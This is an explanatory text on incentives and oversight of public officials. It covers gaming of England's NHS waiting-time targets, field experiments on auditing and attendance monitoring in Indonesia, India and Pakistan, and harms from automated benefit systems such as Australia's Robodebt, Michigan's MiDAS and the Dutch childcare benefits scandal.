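In 2000 a patient of England's National Health Service (NHS) could wait up to 18 months for a planned operation. The government ordered hospitals to cut the maximum wait to 12 months by March 2003, nine by March 2004 and six by the end of 2005. It also published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. Managers' incentives came mainly from the effects on their careers and reputations, not from bonuses. Those at poorly rated trusts could lose their jobs, and those at highly rated trusts gained more freedom.

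Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. The reported results were impressive. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The proportion of patients in England who spent over four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

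Some of these figures were unreliable. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but in a survey only 77 per cent of patients said so. Bevan and Hood also collected examples of gaming:

- Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some of their times, and in some records a suspicious number of ambulances arrived just inside the limit.
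- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Patients had to move from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a consequence.

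The eye clinic is a grim example of the multitask problem. Only new appointments counted toward the target, so managers moved doctors' time away from follow-up appointments to new ones.

Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) addressed this question by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own, and Scotland did not adopt the English regime. If waiting times fell more in England than in Scotland after 2000, the English policy is a likely cause.

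The published data were misleading in Scotland too. Scottish hospitals gave some patients a special code, for example because they had turned down a date or because doctors considered them a low priority, and the official statistics left these patients out. In December 2002 they made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with and without these patients, and again with records of people who had received treatment. In every version, the English policy reduced waiting. The share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points relative to Scotland.

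In a second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for harmful side effects. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent. English hospitals took some patients off their lists, temporarily or permanently, to help meet the target. But the researchers found no fall in emergency admissions, no sign that urgent patients had lost their place to less urgent ones, and no increase in death rates.

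*Space, place and (waiting) time*, a more critical account of NHS policy, argues instead that overall hospital activity hardly increased and that hospitals met the targets by treating the longest waiters ahead of patients with more urgent needs. The claim about activity partly fits Propper and colleagues' data, in which planned admissions roughly levelled off in England after 2000 while they fell in Scotland. Much of the 11 per cent is therefore a decline that England avoided. Propper and colleagues have better evidence than the critics on whether hospitals neglected urgent patients, but death rates would miss some kinds of harm, such as blindness caused by cancelled clinic appointments.

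The targets seem to have shortened waits substantially, but they also seem to have led to some dishonesty and, in a few places, harmed patients' health. The comparison cannot show whether the targets would have worked without the threat of dismissal, because England introduced both together.

The NHS regime may have worked better than the American training scheme because its measure was closer to what people wanted. Patients benefit directly from a shorter wait, but whether a trainee has a job on a particular day is a poor measure of what the course achieved. Success may not last, however. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, a study of a similar policy, found that hospitals became better at gaming the target the longer it was in place.

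### Officials who care about the work

Bevan and Hood thought that the amount of gaming depends partly on who works in a service. Some people report their own failures. Others try to meet a target honestly but start to game it if they see honest colleagues losing out, so targets can turn what the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand called "knights" into "knaves".

Besley (2005), in *The New Political Economy*, quotes David Hume's advice that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave who acts only from private interest. James Perry and Lois Wise challenged this view of officials in *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990). They defined public service motivation as a tendency to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions, such as enjoying a part in making policy, feeling a duty to the public, or caring about the people a programme helps.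 They predicted that people with more of this motivation would be more likely to choose government work and would do it better, and that agencies that attracted them would depend less on money to motivate staff.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak put a similar idea into a principal–agent model. In Besley and Ghatak (2005), *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, an organisation has a mission, and an agent who shares it gains something from success besides money. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to a training centre and *m* to a caseworker who believes in its work. The caseworker chooses the probability of success, *p*, at a personal cost of *p*²/2. With a bonus *b* for success, the caseworker will choose *p* = *b* + *m*. If the fixed wage is already as low as it can go, the centre will choose the bonus that maximises

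(0.8 − *b*)(*b* + *m*), so *b* = (0.8 − *m*)/2.

A caseworker who cares only about money (*m* = 0) needs a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.4. One with *m* = 0.4 receives a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.6. The centre gets better results for half the bonus, so it gains a good deal from finding people who share its aims.

Besley and Ghatak also warned that matching people to missions can make an organisation conservative. People who joined because they liked the old mission may work less hard for a new one or resist it, as EPA staff did in 1981.

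The model treats the caseworker's commitment as a constant, but a bonus might reduce it. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli students from door to door to collect for charity. They paid some students nothing and others either 1 or 10 per cent of what they collected, using separate funds. The unpaid students collected the most and those on 1 per cent the least. The small payment may have made students see a good deed as a badly paid job, an effect known as crowding out. Antoinette Weibel, Katja Rost and Margit Osterloh reviewed earlier experiments in 2010 and found that performance pay tended to improve results on dull tasks and worsen them on interesting ones.

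A student collecting for charity for an afternoon is in a very different position from a career official, and rewards at work do not always crowd out motivation. Simon Burgess and colleagues studied team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus, the British agency that helps unemployed people find work. As Courty and Marschke summarise the results in Heckman and colleagues' book, the bonuses affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on measures of quality. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts when staff put more effort into the work that is measured better, but it does not show that they stopped caring about the rest of their work.

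A target can also support motivation if staff agree with it. Propper and colleagues suggest that a prominent target may become a mission that unites employees, particularly when almost everyone thinks performance needs to improve. Many doctors and nurses presumably disliked long waits as much as patients did. Propper and colleagues add that incentives may usefully discourage work that officials value more than the public does.

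The wider evidence is more favourable to performance pay than the evidence from the American training scheme. Zahid Hasnain, Nick Manning and Jan Pierskalla reviewed studies from several disciplines in 2014 and found that most reported positive effects. But most of these studies concerned teaching, health care or tax collection, where some results are easy to observe. The reviewers found too little evidence to judge whether performance pay helps or harms the work of civil servants whose tasks are complex and hard to measure.

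## 2003 to 2021: field experiments with officials

The government imposed its waiting-time targets on every hospital in England at once, so researchers had to use Scotland as a comparison. From 2003 economists ran trials that randomly assigned officials to closer monitoring or new rewards. If enough offices take part, the groups should differ little in other ways, so a later gap in results probably comes from the monitoring or rewards. The best-known trials took place in Indonesia, India and Pakistan.

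### Audits and open meetings in Java

In 2003, each of 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java was about to surface a dirt road, typically with a government grant of about $8,800. A team elected by the village bought the materials, hired workers and reported its spending to a public meeting. The national audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. For the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), the agency told 283 randomly chosen villages, before building began, that it would certainly audit them.

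Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The researchers built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft.

Villages that had not been promised an audit could not account for 27.7 per cent of their spending on the road. The promise of an audit cut this by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

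About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited, probably because officials were not sure to be punished. The auditors found fault in 90 per cent of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or an irregular tender, which would not support a prosecution. They read their findings to an open village meeting, so officials mainly risked embarrassment or defeat at the next election. Olken estimated that audits would cut missing spending to 6 per cent where the village head faced re-election within two years.

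Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. They may have done this instead of stealing, although officials who feared an audit may also have wanted workers they could trust.

Olken also tested a kind of fire alarm. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, so in some villages the researchers sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings about the road. In others, they included a form for anonymous comments with the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending hardly changed on average. The invitations reduced theft from the wage bill, which cost particular workers money they could notice was missing, but not theft of materials, which cost everyone a little and made up most of the losses. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village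 leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

### Two attendance schemes in one district

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian district of Udaipur, ran small village schools with one teacher each. In September 2003 it gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days and 50 rupees for every further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and heard the usual reminders to attend.

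Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, sent observers on unannounced visits over 30 months. Teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others. Teachers who came to school were equally likely to be teaching in both groups, so the multitask problem did not appear. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a modest gain.

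The cameras introduced monitoring and attendance pay together, but the pay rule helps to separate their effects. A teacher who has worked only five days, with five left in the month, cannot get past ten days. Coming to school earns that teacher nothing more until the next month, although the camera still records every absence. Duflo and colleagues found that attendance among teachers in this position jumped when the new month began. Teachers who had already passed ten days did not show this jump. The researchers also built a fuller model of the teachers' choices, and their results suggested that money alone could explain the difference between the two groups of schools. With the bonus set to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools.

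Four years after the scheme began, attendance was still higher in the camera schools (72 per cent) than in the others (61 per cent).

Seva Mandir then helped the district government try something similar with nurses, who were often absent from their rural health posts. From early 2006, nurses at randomly chosen posts stamped a register three times a day with a locked time clock. Nurses who worked alone did this only on Mondays. The charity sent the records to the health administration, which was supposed to dock the pay of any nurse absent for more than half the monitored days and suspend anyone who was absent that often again.

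Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, report these results for Mondays at posts with one nurse:

| Period | Monitored nurses present | Comparison nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

Nobody visited the comparison posts before September 2006, so the first gap is less certain than it looks. But a second trial, at posts with two nurses, also showed a clear improvement at first, which had disappeared by the summer of 2007.

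As the nurses stopped coming to work, the registers showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly working elsewhere, and more days with a broken clock, but recorded absences did not rise. Some clocks looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. Only the nurses' superiors at larger health centres could check the exemptions. Most of the growth in exemptions was for surveys and vaccination trips, which nobody could verify, while the number of official meetings had not increased. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for the health centres' own lists of exemptions, officials would not share them.

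The head of the district had wanted the scheme, so the health officials could hardly refuse to run it, but they had to deal with the angry nurses. Granting exemptions let them obey the order on paper and avoid the quarrel. Patients put little pressure on the officials. Even when nurses came to work, a post averaged fewer than one patient at any given time, because most people had turned to private doctors and traditional healers.

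### Accurate records without penalties

In 2010 the Indian state of Karnataka designed a more ambitious scheme and planned to extend it statewide if it worked. Staff at 140 health centres, chosen at random from 322, pressed a thumb to a reader when they arrived and left. The readers sent the data to a central office every day, and the state intended to deduct unexplained absences from each person's leave.

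Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) report in *The devil is in the details* that the readers raised staff presence by 14.7 per cent. Presence before the trial was only 43 per cent (Hanna and Dhaliwal 2014, *Deal with the Devil*), so this was probably a gain of about six percentage points. The gain came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, mostly because they were there more in the mornings. Doctors had been present only 36 per cent of the time, and the readers had no detectable effect on their attendance.

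The state never deducted the leave. Its civil service rules made deductions harder than it had expected, and the local officials who supervised the doctors approved most of their requests for exemptions. These officials thought it acceptable for a doctor to attend about half the required days. When Dhaliwal and Hanna asked them to rank their health centres from best to worst, the rankings were unrelated to attendance. The state held video conferences to urge the officials to be stricter, but absence did not change.

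Attendance records can improve while the incentive to attend weakens. Suppose a nurse loses 500 rupees for each absence that her supervisor knows about and does not excuse. If a paper register reveals one absence in ten and the supervisor excuses none, she loses an average of 50 rupees per absence. If a thumbprint reader reveals every absence but the supervisor excuses 95 per cent of them, she loses an average of only 25.

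The state also had a defensible reason to be lenient, because it was short of doctors and they could often earn more in private practice. Suppose a doctor could earn 110 privately, while the state pays 100 and overlooks absences worth another 15 to the doctor. If the state enforces attendance without raising pay, its job is worth only 100 and the doctor will leave. In the hidden-action model, strict enforcement would violate the participation constraint. The state may have been making the same kind of choice as the agency that knowingly let its retired doctor skim the files.

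Some evidence supports the state's fear. Doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, and fewer nurses, pharmacists and technicians applied to transfer there. But the trial could not measure how many doctors would have left under strict rules, because the state did not enforce any.

The leniency had different causes in the two places. In Udaipur, the officials who could punish absence bore the burden of doing so and gained almost nothing. In Karnataka, the state was divided between making doctors attend and retaining them. The standard model leaves out both difficulties because its principal is unified and always enforces the contract as written. Moe had criticised the theory of congressional control on similar grounds.

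The Karnataka scheme did reduce the share of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms, by 4.6 percentage points, perhaps because nurses had more time for pregnant women. But families paid more for deliveries, and mothers were less likely to know about the state benefits they were owed. Some staff may have charged patients more to make up for lost free time.

The state later ended the programme, according to *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, an account by J-PAL, the research centre that Dhaliwal directs. *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance* (Annapurna, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the health department announced plans to use face recognition in government hospitals and to base doctors' salaries on the days and hours the system verifies. The department was responding to complaints that some doctors recorded their attendance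 biometrically and then left.

Tying doctors' pay directly to the attendance record might provide the penalty that was missing before. It would be harder to excuse absences informally, but somebody would still have to decide which absences count as official duty, and the state would still have to compete with private hospitals for doctors.

### When the monitor is an agent too

Supervisors and auditors are also agents, and a principal can try to change their incentives. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for honesty might lose business. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

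For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

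Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance and still look plausible. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

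The factories also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most. They had reason to worry about accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. In Karnataka, by contrast, better information led to almost no penalties.

The trial changed all the parts at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, a lenient auditor would attract customers even if some measurements were repeated. If an auditor had a guaranteed fee but faced no checks, a factory could still bribe the auditor.

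Monitors can also do harm when they are too slow. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, officials who buy supplies for government offices need approval from a separate group of auditors. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested two changes with 600 of these procurement officers in 26 districts. One moved some authority from the auditors to the officers, and the other offered the officers bonuses for performance. Greater autonomy reduced the prices they paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect overall, but the averages hide a pattern:

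| Auditor's behaviour | Effect of more autonomy | Effect of bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Often delays approvals until the end of the financial year | Lower prices | Little or none |
| Approves purchases without such delays | Little or none | Lower prices |

An officer can bargain hard to earn a bonus, but this achieves little if the auditor then delays the paperwork, because a supplier who expects to wait months for payment will probably ask for more money. If the auditor is prompt, giving the officer more autonomy removes little delay, and the officer's own effort matters more.

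In an earlier draft, Bandiera and colleagues explain this with a model in which both the officer and the auditor may depart from what the government wants. In the model, the government should give more authority to whichever is closer to its own aims. This extends the ally principle to a principal that must choose between two imperfect agents.

In *Autonomy*, a summary for the economics website VoxDev, the researchers argue that elaborate checks before purchases are "probably doing more harm than good" in many places. They suggest giving officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. The Javanese audits give this some support, since the prospect of a later inspection was enough to reduce theft. But the researchers acknowledge that more autonomy might eventually attract dishonest people to the job, which a short trial could not detect.

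### Bonuses and bribes

Tax collection seems suited to performance pay because revenue is easy to measure. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested this with property taxes, also in Punjab. They randomly assigned 482 local tax units to three bonus schemes and a comparison group. The simplest scheme rewarded only revenue above its past average. According to IGC, the research centre that supported the study, another scheme also rewarded accurate assessments and satisfied taxpayers, and a third combined a fixed payment with a year-end bonus.

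After two years, revenue was about 10 per cent higher in the units with bonuses than in the others, having grown 46 per cent faster. The scheme that rewarded revenue alone raised it most, by about 14 per cent, and did little damage to taxpayers' satisfaction, less than the multitask model predicts.

But Khan and colleagues found that the extra money came from a small number of properties that collectors had begun to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before and reported paying higher bribes.

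A simple bargain can produce both results. Suppose an owner should pay 100 in tax but pays only 40 because the collector undervalues the property. The owner saves 60, and if they share this equally, the bribe is 30. Now suppose the collector can earn a bonus of 30 per cent of any extra revenue. An honest valuation would earn the collector 18, so the bribe must first cover that. They then split the remaining 42, so the bribe rises to 18 + 21 = 39, while the government still receives 40.

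With another owner, colluding might also carry a risk of exposure that the owner and the collector count as a loss of 50. They would still gain 10 by colluding if there were no bonus, but with a bonus they would have to give up another 18, so the collector values the property honestly and the government receives 100.

The scheme succeeded if judged only by revenue, but a legislature that also cared about how officials treat citizens might not call it a success, because most of the affected owners lost money to the collector and the public gained nothing from them. The standard model leaves out this cost because its agent deals only with the principal and cannot bargain with a third party.

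### Where the model's predictions held

The trials largely supported the prediction that officials respond to rewards and penalties. Even the nurses came to work more often while they expected to lose pay for absences. The trials also show that the standard model's assumption that officials will avoid effort fits some public services better than others. Brehm and Gates found that most American officials worked hard with little supervision, but many Indian nurses and doctors were absent more often than present.

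The village officials and tax collectors may have shifted their misconduct to whatever nobody measured, but not all officials did. The teachers with cameras taught as much as their colleagues when they were in class. Nurses monitored only on Mondays were, if anything, also present more often on other days. For a teacher, the main burden of the job was probably getting to the school and staying there, so measuring attendance captured most of what the charity wanted.

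Whether monitoring had a lasting effect seems to have depended on who could cancel its consequences:

| Officials or auditors | Who applied the reward or penalty | Room to waive it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers with cameras | The charity that employed them | Little, because pay followed a formula | Absence halved, with a smaller effect after four years |
| Environmental auditors | The researchers, from a central fund | Little, because pay followed a formula | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
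| Village road officials | Mostly villagers, after a public reading | Some | Missing spending down by about 30% |
| Nurses with time clocks | Local health officials | A great deal | No effect after about 16 months |
| Doctors with thumbprint readers | Local health officials and the state | A great deal | No detectable effect |

These trials involved different jobs, employers and places, so the pattern suggests but does not prove that discretion over penalties made the difference. The two most successful schemes also relied on a charity or a research team to apply the rules. A government copying them would have to use its own officials, who might have the same reasons to grant exemptions as the health officials in Udaipur.

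## 2013 to 2023: automated systems take over caseworkers' decisions

The health officials in Udaipur undid the time-clock scheme by excusing absences. Software that applies penalties automatically makes this harder, because no official has to face an angry nurse. Benefit and tax agencies had been automating decisions for decades, mostly to handle more cases with fewer staff. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that this automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system.

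### From caseworkers to system designers

In a street-level bureaucracy, a term that comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, the officials who deal with citizens decide their cases with a good deal of freedom. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that leaves them little to decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, computers handle routine cases from start to finish, and people deal only with enquiries, objections and the system itself. Bovens and Zouridis traced all three stages in the history of Dutch student grants:

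| Stage | How the agency handled a routine application |
|---|---|
| Street-level, until the 1960s | An official judged whether the student was gifted enough and poor enough, and set the amount |
| Screen-level, fully by 1986 | Staff typed in the student's form, and the computer made the decision and printed it |
| System-level, from the late 1990s | Students increasingly entered their own data, and the system could take income figures from the tax authorities |

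Designers, who include lawyers and policy staff as well as programmers, still have to turn the law into a program. They choose definitions, settle what vague terms mean and decide which databases to link. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to spread fastest in large, centralised agencies that apply laws with an "if this, then that" structure. An income test has this structure, unlike a test of "suitable work".

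This change might help the legislature, which could ask an expert to read one program instead of facing 10,000 case files it could never read. Woodrow Wilson argued in 1887 that the public can watch concentrated power more easily than divided power. But in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, years passed before anyone with authority looked closely at what the designers had done.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

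Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight. Claimants report these earnings themselves, while the tax office holds figures from employers that may cover a whole year. For a long time the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the two and sent about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

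From 2015 the department replaced most of this work with an automated scheme that the public came to call Robodebt. The software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. If claimants did not explain why the result differed from the earnings they had reported, the department raised a debt, could add a 10 per cent penalty, and could take the money from their benefits or tax refunds.

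Suppose a benefit is worth 400 a fortnight, less half of any earnings. A student works for 13 fortnights, earns 1,000 in each and claims nothing. She then loses the job and receives 400 in each of the other 13 fortnights. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But her annual earnings are 13,000, which the software spreads over the year as 500 a fortnight. With earnings of 500 she would have been entitled to only 150, so she appears to owe

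13 × 250 = 3,250,

or 3,575 with the penalty.

Another student might actually have earned 500 every fortnight and hidden it in the 13 fortnights when he claimed. He would owe exactly 3,250. Both students have the same annual figure, so it cannot show which was honest. A compliance officer could have found out by phoning the employers. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article by an expert witness to the later inquiry, notes that the method works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not align.

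The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this had happened. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would apply averaging to most of the rest. By January 2017, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme had debts based on averaging.

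### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy, and in late 2014 its lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the payments department told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. One of them, the future prime minister Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should develop the plan and consider changes to the law.

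Eleven days later, a draft of the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped, because the proposal still included the same number of reviews and almost the same savings.

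These officials worked hard, unlike the agent in the standard model, who avoids effort. The Royal Commission was struck by how far they would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". They had multiple principals. Parliament had told them, through the Social Security Act, to use actual fortnightly income, while the government wanted money back from claimants. They did what the government wanted and concealed the conflict from Cabinet, which therefore approved the scheme without knowing that it conflicted with the Act.

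The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that a senior official in the payments department had intentionally misled the policy department in 2015, and that a senior official in the policy department had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, whom the Royal Commission had judged more harshly. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

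### Why the complaints did not stop it

Cabinet did not receive the early legal warnings. Later warnings reached people who could have acted on them but had reasons not to. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers ran many stories about false debts, and the main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed.

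Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept a debt because it was based on averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The department recalculated the debts of the people who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal its losses, though an appeal might have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal, and the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read an important 2017 decision against the scheme. The manager told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

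Fire-alarm oversight has this weakness when complaints go mainly to the agency that caused the problem. A legislator may win votes by fixing an error, but the department would have lost its savings by doing so.

The Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, and did so in early 2017. Officials in the policy department first supplied a new legal opinion that defended averaging without citing any law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and said that the payments department had since changed the plan to let people correct the figures, although the plan had always allowed this. The Ombudsman relied on the officials' account and concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof whenever anyone complained, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

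In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the policy department never asked for a final version. Two claimants forced the government to address the question by going to the Federal Court. The payments department tried to end the first case by recalculating the debt to zero, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and two months later the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

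The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit them. It also proposed publishing important tribunal decisions and creating a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. These proposals would make it harder for an agency to control what its overseers learn.

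### What Robodebt cost

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action for about A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in 2021.

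The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants appealed against their own settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation and covers a new claim of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the lead claimant had twice faced demands for a debt of more than A$14,000.

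SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for compensation and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the package of measures that included Robodebt.

Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the payments department, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that claimants who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the court also awarded A$35 million to the company that financed the case, and that the company has appealed over its payout.

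### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared claimants' statements with employers' records to find discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it could create discrepancies itself by spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often sent this only to an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Fraud requires intent, so the agency was treating a failure to reply as evidence of intent.

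The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment and interest. A person who had supposedly received 1,000 too much owed at least 5,000, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. Many people first heard of the accusation when the agency took their money, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. State auditors found that most calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered.

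The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants' lawyers had begun to challenge them. It then reviewed its own decisions. An early review covered 22,427 automatic findings and reversed 93 per cent of them. The complete results were slightly better:

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
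| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these amount to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Some of the people involved may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, since the review covered only whether they had committed fraud.

The penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's work. The fund's balance rose from about $3 million to about $69 million in just over a year, and in 2016 the legislature used $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The agency therefore gained from false accusations, and so did the legislature, the principal that should have been supervising it.

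The incentive could be strong even when many claimants contested the accusations. Suppose each false accusation brings in a penalty of 4,000 if the claimant pays, and costs the agency 500 in staff time if the claimant contests it and wins. The agency makes money overall if more than one in nine of the accused pay. Even if nobody made this calculation, an agency whose income is growing has little reason to ask why it is finding so much fraud.

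The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to a fair process, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement that received final court approval in early 2024. When a computer flags a discrepancy, state law now requires an employee to examine the facts before the agency finds fraud on that basis.

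### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a statistical model to give each application a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The officials did not see why the model had produced a high score. In 2020 the national data protection authority found that the administration had used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of the indicators, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

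A high score led only to an inspection. The strict recovery rule caused much of the harm afterwards. Suppose a year of childcare costs 10,000, of which the benefit covers 8,000 and the parents must pay 2,000. If they can prove they paid only 1,800 of their share, then under a proportionate rule 9,800 of the cost would count and they would repay 160. The tax administration instead demanded the whole 8,000 back. It believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019.

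Some of the best-known cases began with a fraud team rather than the model. In 2014 the team stopped the benefits of hundreds of families because they had all used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a 2013 television programme exposed benefit fraud by criminal gangs, and the government expected the extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself.

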